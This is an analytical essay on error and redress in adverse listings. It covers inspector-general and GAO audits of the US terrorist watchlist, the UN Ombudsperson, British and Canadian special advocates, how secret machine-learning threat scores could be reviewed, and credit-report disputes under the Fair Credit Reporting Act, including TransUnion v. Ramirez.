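In September 2007, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General reported on the Terrorist Screening Center, as the Threat Screening Center was then called. The list had grown from 150,000 records in April 2004 to 724,442 in April 2007. Records outnumber people because someone who uses an alias can have a record for each name. The auditors compared 105 records that had already been through the Center's routine quality checks with what other agencies held, and found errors or inconsistencies in 38%. Thirty-five records had identifying details that differed between databases, seven were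 missing from screening systems that should have had them, and five contained the wrong instructions for officers handling the person.

The auditors tested whether the data were complete and consistent, not whether the evidence justified each listing, so the 38% figure is not the share of listed people who were innocent. Some errors helped suspects, because their records never reached the border officers who might have stopped them. Other errors, such as a wrong date of birth, can lead officers to stop the wrong person.

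The routine checks missed so much partly because the Center's analysts worked in different ways. Some read all the documents behind a record, while others relied on a summary. They had a few days of training, and nobody regularly reviewed their work. They found problems faster than other agencies fixed them, so the backlog grew from 177 problems in November 2006 to 2,514 in March 2007.

A separate review came closer to examining whether people belonged on the list. In July 2006, a White House committee issued guidance on how to apply the No Fly criteria, and the Center reviewed all 71,872 records then on the No Fly List. By the end of January 2007, it had decided to move 22,412 records to the Selectee List and that another 5,086 belonged on neither list, together more than a third of the original total. The auditors checked 15 records from this review and found no inaccuracies. The sample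 was small, but the result differed sharply from that of the routine checks. The staff made these corrections without anyone having to complain, because they had a clearer rule and took the time to apply it.

### Names that nobody removed

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Processes* (2008) drew on interviews with more than 100 department employees and a sample of nomination files. The auditors checked the files mainly to see whether the FBI kept the supporting documents, which it generally did. The audit gives no error rate. Agents had to file a form to remove a subject from the watchlist after closing a case, but officials at FBI headquarters and at the Center told the auditors they believed agents often failed to do so. Most of the supervisors interviewed did not review their agents' nomination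 forms. Rahinah Ibrahim's listing began with an agent's mistake on a nomination form in 2004, which a second reader might have caught.

The system relied on the source agency to ask for corrections, but some agencies did not know they were the source of records. The National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps a classified database of people linked to international terrorism, was treating some FBI intelligence reports as nominations and recording the FBI as their source. The FBI did not know this, so it never updated or withdrew them. The Drug Enforcement Administration unknowingly owned 40 records, and the US liaison office for Interpol had been the source of about 350 nominations without knowing it.

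*The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009), an audit by the Office of the Inspector General, reviewed the files of 216 terrorism investigations sampled from the FBI's offices in Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis. The sample included 85 closed cases that could be used to test removals. FBI policy generally required agents to remove the subject when a case closed, though they could keep some people who still seemed dangerous. The FBI had no deadline for removals at the time, so the auditors applied the 10 working days it allowed for nominations. Only 17 of the 85 cases passed. The choice of deadline is debatable, but the late removals took 60 days on average.

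The auditors then examined older records. They obtained a list of 68,669 identities that the FBI had supplied and found that 35% were not linked to a current terrorism case. Some of the case codes were out of date, so a missing link did not necessarily mean that a listing was wrong. The auditors traced 101 of the people behind such records. The FBI was still investigating 39 of them or could otherwise justify keeping them. It removed 59, two of whom were dead.

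| Group examined | Result |
|---|---|
| 85 closed FBI cases (2009) | 61 late removals, taking 60 days on average; 7 people still listed against FBI policy |
| 101 people whose records showed no current terrorism case (2009) | 59 listed without justification, on average for 1,112 days after their cases closed |
| 39 FBI headquarters records with no current terrorism case (2009) | 31 from closed cases or with no explanation |
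| People the FBI was not itself investigating (2014) | About 78 days to remove someone after clearing them |

Screeners encountered ten of the 59 people a total of 49 times while they were wrongly listed. The people may not have noticed some of those encounters, such as a check on a visa application. Complaints would have done little for this group, because a person has to suspect a listing before disputing it, and someone the FBI investigated and quietly cleared may never have known about the case.

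The same audit found that in 15% of the investigations, the FBI had failed to list a subject it should have listed, and that 78% of the nominations auditors timed were late. Because there were errors in both directions, the evidence does not suggest that agents were deliberately keeping innocent people on the list. One agent said he had forgotten the paperwork, and others did not treat removals as a high priority. A more worrying finding was that over 62,000 records were about people the FBI had never investigated for terrorism. Most of these came from fingerprints of military detainees in Afghanistan and Iraq, which the FBI passed on without reviewing each case. The auditors called the controls on such nominations "weak or nonexistent".

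By the time of the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's management of terrorist watchlist nominations* (2014), the FBI had made changes to keep the list more accurate and current, but delays remained. Courthouse News reports that the FBI typically took 44 business days to add people it was not investigating and about 78 days to remove them after deciding they were no longer a threat. The 78-day figure does not show that removals had slowed from the earlier 60 days, because the earlier figure was for people the FBI had itself investigated. According to The Washington Times (2014), Inspector General Michael Horowitz blamed "redundant and inefficient processes" at headquarters and recommended a dozen changes.

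### What a complaint sets off

The 2007 audit was also the first to look closely at complaints. The Center set up a redress office in 2005, and by February 2007 the office had closed 388 of the 438 complaints it had received. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General reviewed 20 complaint files and found that staff had followed their procedures and reached an appropriate result in every one. But the Center's data showed that 45% of the watchlist records involved in complaints needed changing or deleting. That figure includes both small corrections and removals, so it doesn't measure how many complainants should never have been listed. In some cases, the agency that supplied the record may already have been updating it. In others, the redress staff found an inaccuracy or discovered information that nobody had passed on to the Center.

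GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) covers complaints that US persons (citizens, nationals and permanent residents) sent to DHS TRIP between December 7, 2021 and September 30, 2023. Of roughly 20,000 complaints, only 289, or about 1.5%, were related to the watchlist. The rest had other causes, such as random selection for extra screening.

| Outcome of the 289 inquiries | Number |
|---|---|
| No change in watchlist status | 171 |
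| Removed from the watchlist | 88 |
| Not on the watchlist, but misidentified as someone who was | 21 |
| Downgraded to a less restrictive part of the watchlist | 9 |

The government removed or downgraded 97 of the 268 listed people who complained (36%), not counting 21 complainants who were never on the list. That is a surprisingly high success rate for people who mostly did not know whether they were listed. A downgrade is only a partial success, because someone who moves from the No Fly List to the Expanded Selectee List can fly again but still faces enhanced screening.

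By contrast, the Oversight Board found that no final-stage review by the TSA Administrator had removed or downgraded anyone. GAO's figures are consistent with this, but they cover very few people. One US person asked for a final-stage decision during those 22 months and stayed on the list. Nine asked for the reasons behind their No Fly listings. By the end of September 2023, the government had downgraded one of them, and the other eight cases were still open.

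The most likely explanation is that a complaint makes officials look at the file again, and that this second look usually matters more than anything the applicant writes. At the first stage, the applicant has been given no reasons to respond to. The Center checks its databases and asks other agencies for updates, and it may learn that a case has closed or that an allegation was false. Lawsuits can have a similar effect. According to GAO, when the Center learns that someone who has complained to DHS TRIP has also sued, it gives the agencies involved 10 days to send any updates, which may lead to the person's removal from the list. This may help explain why plaintiffs sometimes come off the No Fly List during their cases, although the government may also want to end the lawsuit.

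The lack of reversals at the final stage does not prove that applicants' arguments never work, because the Center can remove someone as soon as it has read the written reply. The Administrator therefore sees only the listings that the Center wants to keep. Jamal Tarhuni's account of his trips to Libya seems to have helped him, since the government cited it. GAO's figures do not show why each of the 88 people came off the list, and some might have come off at their next routine review even if they had not complained. Still, if applicants' arguments often changed minds, the Administrator would probably have reversed at least a few listings.

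The two reports cover different people. GAO's 289 inquiries came from US persons with any watchlist problem, while the Board's finding concerns only the few No Fly cases that reached the Administrator. Neither figure gives an error rate for the whole watchlist, because people who complain are a small, non-random sample of those listed. The Board counted about 6,000 Americans among more than a million people on the list, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. If the number of Americans was similar in 2022 and 2023, fewer than one in twenty of them complained over those 22 months.

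The 2007 audit also found that the Center took 67 days on average to finish its part of handling a complaint, falling to 57 days for complaints it received in the second half of 2006. Of the 50 complaints still open in February 2007, two had been open for more than 180 days. The Center was slow to reach its own conclusions, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center were slow to respond, and some screening agencies were slow to enter corrections after everyone had agreed on them. The auditors recommended a time standard for each phase.

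In March 2025, nearly 18 years later, GAO was still recommending that the agencies set overall time frames for watchlist complaints, including those about the No Fly List. In Khalid's case, about three years passed between the flight he could not board and the Administrator's decision.

### Stopping the wrong person

When an officer's computer shows a possible match, the officer contacts the Center, whose staff check whether the person is the one on the list. Between December 2003 and May 2007, the Center recorded more than 99,000 of these encounters. In 43.4% of them, the officer had the wrong person. The staff confirmed a match in 53.4% and could not resolve the remaining 3.2%, which they sent to the FBI. The Oversight Board put the share of wrong matches at 41% as of 2022, little changed from about 15 years earlier.

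These percentages are shares of the encounters that officers refer, which involve only a tiny fraction of the people screened. In early 2007, government systems screened about 270 million people a month. If referrals were running at their average rate, the Center was clearing about 1,000 wrongly matched people a month, or roughly one for every 250,000 screened. That false positive rate is far lower than the one in the worked example of a million people, but because real targets are so rare, more than four referrals in ten were still wrong.

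A steady mismatch rate may reflect a tradeoff rather than neglect. The agencies could reduce it by requiring a closer match before an officer calls, but they would then miss more suspects whose names have several spellings or whose birth dates are uncertain. The call also provides a quick correction, including for people who would never file a complaint. But the traveler has to wait during the call, perhaps in handcuffs, and may have to go through it again on the next trip.

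Some fixes for repeated mismatches are simple. Customs and Border Protection can create an override so that its officers stop referring a cleared traveler for further inspection. TSA keeps a Cleared List of people it has confused with someone on the watchlist, and people on the Cleared List can enter a redress number when they book a flight. Preventing repeated mismatches is probably the most useful thing DHS TRIP can do for those 21 misidentified complainants.

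But those 21 people are a small part of the problem. The 41% covers encounters in general, including traffic stops and border crossings, while the 21 are US persons who wrote to DHS TRIP about travel. In 2007, the inspector general's auditors suggested that the Center program its system to trigger a full review of any record that had caused a certain number of encounters, so that a review would not depend on a complaint. They also noted that the Center had no policy for using encounter data to reduce misidentifications, although nearly half of the calls it received were about the wrong person.

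### Disclosure, lawyers and unfinished reforms

The Oversight Board published its report on January 23, 2025, with seven recommendations for improving the watchlist. Just Security published a critical commentary arguing that the findings warranted a major overhaul. The Board's members disagreed over whether the government should tell people they are listed. Sharon Bradford Franklin and Edward Felten favored more disclosure, and Beth Williams opposed it.

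GAO's numbers give each side something to work with. After looking again at the 268 listed complainants, the government left the status of 171 unchanged. If it had confirmed every listing, it would have alerted all of these people, at least some of whom could be dangerous. (The few on the No Fly List could already find out.)

The case for disclosure rests more on the 88 people who came off the list. In its standard letter, DHS TRIP may tell travelers that officials have made any necessary changes to their records, but it does not tell them what the old records contained. People who never learn they were listed cannot ask the police departments and private bodies that received the listing to correct their files or reverse decisions based on it.

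The Board's report also considered a proposal for security-cleared counsel, which the Ninth Circuit had declined to require in *Kashem*. GAO's figures suggest that few lawyers would need to see secret files. In 22 months, only nine US persons asked for the reasons behind a No Fly listing. More would probably ask if they had a lawyer who could read the file, but even ten times as many would be about 50 a year, which a small panel could handle.

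GAO concentrated on how the agencies run the existing process. In a restricted report in March 2025, it made 24 recommendations, four of them still secret, to seven agencies. The agencies agreed with all 24. By August 2025, they had carried out one, that the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office monitor how quickly it handles redress inquiries. The other 23 were still open, though five months is a short time to change rules that several agencies share.

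Several of the open recommendations address problems the inspector general had found more than 15 years earlier. GAO wants the National Counterterrorism Center to conduct a yearly review of the US persons it has nominated, and to set deadlines for correcting and removing their records. GAO also wants the Threat Screening Center to monitor whether it finishes its twice-yearly reviews of listed US persons on time. Those reviews matter particularly to Khalid because the route back to court that Judge Pillard described depends on them. Another recommendation would help people, such as truck drivers or contractors, who appeal the loss of a federal credential or security clearance. When the Threat Screening Center learns of such an appeal, it would ask for updated information and review the person's watchlist status if appropriate.

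The Oversight Board is in a poor position to press for its own recommendations. On January 27, 2025, four days after the watchlist report came out, the Trump administration removed Felten and another member, Travis LeBlanc. In *Complaint*, LeBlanc and Felten (2025) argue that the removals were unlawful because the administration gave no cause. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that Williams was the only member left by April 2026. Williams was also the member who had opposed telling people that they are on the watchlist. The Board was still publishing, and that month it backed Section 702, a law that allows agencies to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. A critic quoted by Nextgov said that the Board was meant to be independent and have several members, but that it now has only one and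 is not independent.

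## Independent review of secret evidence

When a listed traveler complains to DHS TRIP, the Threat Screening Center reviews its own file. If the case goes to court, judges read the secret evidence without hearing the traveler's response to it. The United Nations and several countries bring in an outsider instead. The UN's Ombudsperson investigates petitions from people on its terrorism sanctions list and recommends whether to remove them. Britain and Canada appoint special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who argue on behalf of someone who may not see the evidence. These arrangements were developed to handle evidence from informants, intercepted calls and analysts' reports, not from machine learning.

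### Why the UN created an Ombudsperson

The UN publishes its list of people and groups linked to ISIL and Al-Qaida, with a short summary of the reasons for each entry, so a listed person at least knows they are on it. States propose names, and a committee of the Security Council's 15 members approves them. Every UN member must then freeze the person's assets and bar them from entering or crossing its territory.

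In October 2001, the Committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of Al-Qaida, which he denied. The European Union froze his assets without showing him any evidence. At the time, a person could come off the list only if a government took up the case and every Committee member agreed. Kadi sued in the EU's courts. In September 2008, the European Court of Justice ruled that EU measures must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out a UN decision, and it annulled the freeze because the EU had given Kadi no chance to defend himself. European governments now risked having to disobey either the Security Council or their own courts. In December 2009, the Council responded with Resolution 1904, which created the Ombudsperson.

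The EU had meanwhile sent Kadi a summary of the reasons and frozen his assets again. Its courts annulled that decision too, with the final ruling in July 2013. Most of the allegations were specific enough for him to answer, and he had done so in detail, but nobody had given the judges evidence for them. The Committee had already delisted him in October 2012, after he petitioned the Ombudsperson.

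### One petition, from 2023 to 2025

The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025) gives the dates of Lionel Dumont's petition, the 109th that the office accepted. The Ombudsperson at the time was Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia.

Malanjum sent the petition to the Committee on December 28, 2023, beginning a six-month period for gathering information. The Ombudsperson asks for facts and supporting documents from the Committee's members, the state that proposed the listing, the petitioner's home state and any others that may have relevant information. States can ignore the request. In the two cases completed between late March and late September 2024, seven states never replied, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024). Some of the states that had proposed listings sent detailed information,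 while others only gave an opinion.

The next phase is a dialogue with the petitioner. It normally lasts two months, but in Dumont's case it took four. The Ombudsperson usually travels to interview the petitioner, because he considers meeting in person critical to judging someone's credibility and state of mind. In one recent case, meeting the petitioner would have been unsafe, so Malanjum spoke to a relative and a lawyer instead. DHS TRIP has no interview with the petitioner.

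The Ombudsperson then writes a report that recommends keeping or removing the name. He asks whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today, and does not review the Committee's original decision. Someone who never had anything to do with Al-Qaida therefore comes off the list the same way as someone who left it years ago, without a public finding that the listing was a mistake.

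This approach helps petitioners because states weaken their own position when they keep evidence secret. Once a petitioner has explained himself, the Ombudsperson expects states to answer with something beyond the published summary, and can't rely on evidence that a state keeps to itself. In Khalid's case, secrecy did very little to weaken the US government's position, because the judges could rely on a file that he had never seen.

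Malanjum presented his report on Dumont to the Committee on December 23, 2024, and the Committee delisted Dumont on February 21, 2025. Dumont received formal notice in March, with a redacted copy of the report. Until June 2024, petitioners got only a summary. The redacted report is much better than a summary, but it arrives after the decision, so a petitioner who loses can use it mainly to prepare another petition. A repeat petition must contain new information, and Malanjum sent one back because it had none.

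### Sixty days to object

The 60 days between the presentation of Dumont's report and his delisting come from a rule in Resolution 1989, which the Security Council adopted in June 2011. Under the original procedure, the Committee still had to agree unanimously to remove a name, so the state that had proposed the name could block its removal alone. An EU court pointed to this weakness in Kadi's second case in 2010.

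The 2011 rule reverses the burden when the Ombudsperson recommends delisting. The sanctions end 60 days after the Committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep them. A member that cannot get unanimous support can still have the question sent to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. The sanctions then stay in force until the Council decides. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name on the list, it stays unless the whole Committee agrees to remove it.

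The Ombudsperson's recommendations are not formally binding, but in practice they have been close to it. Before its mandate was renewed in 2024, the UN Office of the Ombudsperson stated on its website that the Committee had never overturned one. The low chance of success probably discourages objections, since a state would have to win over 14 others or start a public argument in the Council. Ombudspersons may also have avoided recommendations that a powerful state would fight, which is hard to rule out because the reports are confidential.

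By March 28, 2025, the office had accepted 112 petitions, and the Committee had decided 105 of them after the full process. It granted 72, about 69%, removing 67 people and 28 organizations from the list. Comparing these totals with the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2021) shows that the success rate has fallen.

| Period | Decided | Granted | Refused |
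|---|---|---|---|
| Up to early 2021 | 84 | 62 (74%) | 22 |
| Early 2021 to March 2025 | 21 | 10 (48%) | 11 |
| Total | 105 | 72 (69%) | 33 |

Twenty-one cases are too few to say much about the cause. The people with the strongest grounds may have petitioned first, especially those the Committee listed hastily after September 11, 2001. The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025) records another successful petition, by Hajjaj al-Ajmi of Kuwait, in June 2025.

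Few listed people petition, so the 69%, like GAO's figure for the US watchlist, does not measure the list's error rate. The office received no new petitions between late March and late September 2024. Malanjum thought many listed people had never heard of the procedure.

### What the Ombudsperson lacks

The office cannot compel a state to hand over evidence. It relies on agreements for access to classified material, and by March 2025 it had 22 agreements and one ad hoc arrangement, while the UN had 193 member states. Some officials will discuss sensitive intelligence only in person, so the office needs money for travel. During the UN's recent cash shortage, Malanjum had to cancel interviews with a petitioner and a character witness because the office couldn't fund the trip. The Committee gave him two more months, and he went when funds arrived. Slow translation also delayed decisions.

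The Ombudsperson's own position was weak too. Malanjum (2023) told the Committee in *Remarks of Ombudsperson, Mr. Richard Malanjum, following Secretariat Briefing* that the UN hires the Ombudsperson as a consultant on a series of contracts, with no guarantee of the next one. The political affairs department, part of the UN Secretariat, employed his two staff members and had to approve his travel in advance. He stressed that nobody had ever tried to tell him how to decide a case and that the department had never blocked a trip, but he objected that this depended on the goodwill of the officials then in post. In March 2025, he gave notice that he would resign from October 1. Later that month, the UN Office of the Ombudsperson reported that his contract had become even less secure because it depended on budget approvals, but did not give this as his reason for leaving.

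The Ombudsperson also cannot award compensation. Kadi's assets were frozen for more than ten years, and his delisting did not compensate him for that time. In 2013, the EU's top court ruled that the UN procedure, even with an Ombudsperson, did not provide effective judicial protection, because a person is entitled to have a court declare an unlawful listing void. That declaration can matter to someone whose name has been public for years. In another case that year, the same court let Abdulbasit Abdulrahim continue his suit after he had been delisted, because a ruling might help restore his reputation.

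The mandate of the UN Office of the Ombudsperson runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*, and covers only the ISIL and Al-Qaida list. People on most other UN sanctions lists can send a request to a separate office, which forwards it to governments, but no independent person investigates it.

### A lawyer who cannot talk to the client

Britain created special advocates in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights found that a man facing deportation had no effective way to contest the secret case against him. Special advocates argue that the government should disclose more of its evidence, and they challenge the rest in closed hearings, where they can cross-examine the government's witnesses.

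A special advocate can talk freely to the excluded person until she reads the closed evidence. After that, she needs the court's permission to contact him about the case. He can still write to her, but he does not know what she needs to hear. British advocates have told Parliament that they seldom ask for permission, partly because the government sees the request and can work out what line they are pursuing.

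How much this matters depends on the kind of error. A special advocate could well have discovered the mistake in Rahinah Ibrahim's case by questioning the FBI agent, and Ibrahim had no information to add. Khalid's case is harder. If the sealed file records that he met a certain man in Pakistan when he was 13, an advocate who cannot ask him about it can still question the source's reliability, but only Khalid can explain that the man was his uncle's tenant.

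In 2007, Canada's Supreme Court struck down a system for detaining and deporting foreigners on secret evidence, because nobody in the closed hearings spoke for them. Canada adopted special advocates the next year to fill that role. Once the advocates have read the secret evidence, they need a judge's permission to communicate about the case. In 2014, in the case of Mohamed Harkat, the Supreme Court told judges to grant permission generously and to refuse it only if the government shows a real risk of harmful disclosure.

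Harkat's case also showed how much a closed hearing depends on what the agency reveals. In 2009, the trial judge learned that the intelligence service had not disclosed a lie detector test that cast doubt on one of its informants. The special advocates then won access to the informant's file. Harkat eventually lost, but the judge who ruled against him had much more information about the quality of the evidence than the government first provided.

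### Enough to answer the case

British courts argued for several years over whether a person needs to know anything about the secret evidence against them if a capable lawyer, called a special advocate, is testing it. In June 2009, in a case about a man known as AF, nine judges of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the person does need to know something about it.

The government suspected AF of involvement in terrorism and put him under a control order, which restricted where he could go and whom he could meet. The judges held that he must know enough about the allegations to give his special advocate effective instructions. The government could keep its sources and the details of its evidence secret, but the hearing was unfair if the open case consisted only of general assertions and the decision rested mainly on closed material, however strong that material was.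 The judges were following a European Court of Human Rights ruling from four months earlier. Lord Hoffmann thought that ruling was wrong and agreed only because it bound Britain.

The government argued that disclosure was pointless where it could not change the result. Lord Phillips answered with an earlier judge's warning about "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not". The Ninth Circuit took the opposite view in *Kashem* and called nondisclosure harmless.

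The ruling forced the government to disclose more of its secret evidence or give up its case. It chose to revoke the orders against AF and another man. The courts later quashed both orders from the date they were made, which allowed the men to claim damages. An official who thinks a suspect is dangerous will see the loss of the order as the ruling's main drawback.

This minimum protection does not cover every loss. In 2011, the UK Supreme Court refused to apply it to Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer who lost his security clearance after police arrested his brother and cousin in a terrorism investigation. The court distinguished his discrimination claim from cases about a person's liberty. A British judge might therefore grant or refuse the protection to someone banned from flying.

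### If the secret evidence is a score

If the closed file contains a threat score from a machine-learning model, a reviewer first has to know that the score exists. This may not be obvious if an analyst has turned it into a sentence such as "assessed as a likely associate". The reviewer then needs the inputs, the model's error record and someone able to test the model.

The inputs are the facts about the person that the model used. The Ombudsperson would depend on a state to supply them, and a state that received the score from an ally might not have them. The Ombudsperson could then give the score no weight. A special advocate could ask the court to order the inputs produced, but after reading them she could not freely ask the person whether a phone number or a payment was his. The agency could partly remedy this by disclosing ordinary facts, such as trips and addresses, before the advocate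 opens the closed file, so that the person can point out mistakes. That would not work for facts from an informant or an intercepted call.

The error record should show what share of the people flagged at the threshold in use turned out to be harmless. Overall accuracy is not enough, because when targets are rare, even a very accurate system can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Agencies may not have this record, because they often never learn whether a suspect was harmless. Without it, the reviewer should treat the score as a reason to look for evidence and give it little weight as evidence.

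To test a score, the tester corrects a disputed input, runs the model again and checks whether the person is still above the threshold. This is possible only if the agency saved the inputs and the version of the model that produced the score. Canadian law offers a precedent for requiring agencies to keep such records. In 2008, the Supreme Court ruled that the intelligence service must keep its officers' original notes. The service had been destroying them after writing summaries, and the court reasoned that nobody could check a summary without them. The tester also needs technical skill and a security clearance. Existing reviewers may lack that skill, since the Ombudsperson's office had three people, and both special advocates and the judges who read files alone are lawyers. The court or the Ombudsperson would have to hire an expert, because one employed by the listing agency would not be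 independent of it.

The *AF* rule would be difficult to apply to a score. Telling a man that a model rated him 0.93 gives him nothing to answer. He needs the facts that raised the score, but a model may combine hundreds of weak signals, none suspicious alone, and there may be no central allegation to disclose. The government could also object that naming the most important signals would teach other suspects how to avoid them. This objection is stronger for a model than for most human sources, because the same model scores everyone. Under *AF*, however, the government could not use this objection to keep a control order that rested mainly on the score. It would have to disclose enough for the man to answer, find other evidence it could describe to him, or drop the order.

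## Disputing a credit report

Credit bureaus hold files on roughly 200 million American adults, who can each read their own file and dispute what is in it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 set up the oldest large system of notice, dispute and correction in the US private sector. The Act covers the three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, and companies that run background checks on tenants and job applicants. The bureaus mostly store what lenders and debt collectors send them. Formulas turn these records into credit scores, but the errors people dispute are usually in the records themselves, such as a debt that someone else owes.

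The reports that worried Congress covered much more than debts. Senator William Proxmire, who introduced the bill, described a company with dossiers on 45 million people that included details of their drinking, adultery and marital quarrels, gathered largely by talking to neighbors. *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over hiring software, quotes this history and a warning from the 1970 debates that computers would reduce a person to "impersonal 'blips' and keypunch holes in a stolid and unthinking machine".

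### From refusal to correction

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a car loan because her credit report shows a card debt that she paid off two years ago.

Even before a consumer disputes an entry, the credit bureau must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", so a false entry does not break the law if the bureau's procedures were reasonable.

The bank must then tell her that it relied on a credit report, name the bureau, and explain that she can get a free copy and dispute it. An employer must give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting her, and Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains that it must then wait a reasonable time before it acts. A job applicant can therefore correct an error before the employer rejects her, while a borrower learns of it only after the bank has refused her.

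A person who is refused something because of a credit report has 60 days to ask for a free copy of the report. Anyone can also get a free copy once a year. With a few exceptions, the credit bureau must show them everything in their file, including who has recently received it.

Under *15 USC 1681i*, if she disputes the debt, the bureau must carry out a free "reasonable reinvestigation", normally within 30 days. It can take up to 15 more days if she sends further information during that time. It may reject a frivolous dispute, but it must give her reasons. Otherwise, it must send the dispute and all the relevant information she supplied to the card company within five business days.

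The card company must investigate too. If it finds the entry is wrong, it must send the correction to every national bureau it reported the debt to. She can sue the company for a careless investigation only if she complained through the bureau, not just to the company.

If the card company does not answer or cannot verify the debt, the bureau must delete it. Combined with a deadline, this rule is probably the Act's strongest protection, because the consumer wins the dispute if the company does nothing. The UN Ombudsperson applies a similar principle to states that withhold their evidence. A deleted item can return only if the company certifies that it is accurate, and the bureau must tell the consumer that it has returned.

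The Act also requires the bureau, if the consumer asks, to send the correction to anyone who received the report in the past six months, or in the past two years if it was for a job. DHS TRIP has no equivalent for people removed from the terrorist watchlist. If the bureau keeps the disputed entry, the consumer can add a short statement giving their side.

She can also sue for damages. A bureau that was careless must pay her actual losses and her lawyer's fees. If it broke the law willfully, she can collect between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, and a jury can add punitive damages. However, the Act does not make the bank reconsider her loan. HRExaminer's *Why the Eightfold lawsuit matters and doesn't* makes the same criticism about hiring, where an employer who relied on wrong data does not have to change its decision.

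### A name on a terrorist list

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, to buy a car. According to JD Supra, the credit report that TransUnion sent the dealer contained the alert "INPUT NAME MATCHES NAME ON THE OFAC DATABASE". OFAC is the Treasury office that lists terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business. The salesman refused to sell Ramirez the car, and his wife bought it in her own name.

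Ramirez was not on the list. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021) reports that his name was similar but not identical to a listed person's. TransUnion's software compared only first and last names, though the company also had his date of birth. A federal appeals court had already ruled against TransUnion in 2010 over an alert of the same kind, which matched Sandra Cortez to a listed person 27 years younger.

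TransUnion was searching for rare targets with a very weak test. In his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), Justice Thomas pointed out that the company could not confirm that a single alert it had sold was accurate.

Ramirez first learned of the alert from the salesman. When he asked TransUnion for his file, the copy it sent him did not mention the alert. TransUnion then told him in a separate letter that his name was a potential match, but left out the required summary of his rights.

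Ramirez sued on behalf of the 8,185 people to whom TransUnion had sent a similar letter during seven months of 2011. Midpage's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* lists three claims: TransUnion had not used reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, had not disclosed the whole file, and had not included the summary of rights. A jury awarded each class member about $984 in statutory damages and $6,353 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in total. The Ninth Circuit reduced the punitive damages, bringing the total to about $40 million.

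In June 2021, the Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four. The parties had agreed that TransUnion sent businesses reports containing the alert for only 1,853 class members. The other 6,332 had the alert in their files, but no business had received it during those months. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that only the 1,853 could sue over accuracy. At the reduced rate, their share of the award would have been about $9 million.

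### Why most of the class could not sue

Federal courts can hear a claim for damages only from someone who has suffered a concrete injury. Kavanaugh looked for a harm that courts had traditionally recognized. For the 1,853 people, he found it in defamation, because TransUnion had told businesses something damaging about them. But defamation requires that someone else receive the statement, and the alerts in the other files had not been sent to businesses. He compared them to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer.

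The 6,332 class members also argued that a business might have asked for their reports at any time. Kavanaugh replied that a risk of future harm may justify an order to stop the conduct, but does not by itself justify damages. The claims about the mailings failed for everyone except Ramirez. JD Supra's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action* explains that nobody had shown any other member even opened the envelopes.

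Thomas, usually one of the Court's most conservative members, dissented with its three liberals. He argued that courts had long let people sue over the violation of a private right without proving further loss, and that Congress had given each consumer a right to accurate reporting. He called TransUnion's misconduct "exactly the sort of thing that has long merited legal redress", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*. He also thought the risk was real, since TransUnion had sent out alerts on nearly a quarter of the class in only seven months.

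Justice Kagan agreed with most of this but wrote separately. She would still require a concrete injury, though she expected her approach to lead to the same result as Thomas's in nearly every case (Howe, 2021, *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*). She did not think it speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one.

The dissenters have the better argument about incentives. A bureau is equally careless whether or not a lender orders the report that month, and the best time to remove a false label is before anyone sees it. The ruling took away much of the bureaus' financial reason to remove it that early. In the majority's favor, the award would have paid thousands of dollars each to people who may never have known about the alert. Consumers can still dispute an unsent entry for free, and regulators can still bring cases.

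The outcome in Ramirez's case resembles the Fourth Circuit's ruling for the government in Anas Elhady's watchlist case. Elhady and his fellow plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and Ramirez on a statute, but in both cases the judges gave little weight to a false label that the organization holding it had not made public.

State courts do not have to follow the federal rule on who may sue. Thomas suggested that TransUnion's victory might be "pyrrhic" because consumers could take these claims to state courts instead. Cruz-Alvarez and Todd (2021), two lawyers who considered the ruling largely good for companies facing class actions, also warned that some defendants might come to regret it. California has not settled whether people suing under the Act need a concrete injury. *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, 2026) reports that a state appeals court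 has held that they do not, which conflicts with an earlier decision.

### How often the files are wrong

The best evidence on error rates is more than a decade old. It comes from a Federal Trade Commission study, published in 2013, in which trained staff helped 1,001 consumers read their reports from all three bureaus and dispute any errors that might matter.

| Finding | Share of consumers |
|---|---|
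| Found a possible error that might affect their credit score | about 1 in 4 |
| Had at least one report changed after a dispute | about 1 in 5 |
| Saw their credit score change | slightly more than 1 in 10 |
| Saw a score change by more than 25 points | about 1 in 20 |
| Saw a score change by more than 100 points | about 1 in 250 |

The industry's trade association pointed out that only about 2% of the reports had an error serious enough to make credit more expensive. This is consistent with the Commission's figure of about 5% of consumers, because each consumer has three reports. If the 5% figure applied to all 200 million people with files, about 10 million would have such an error.

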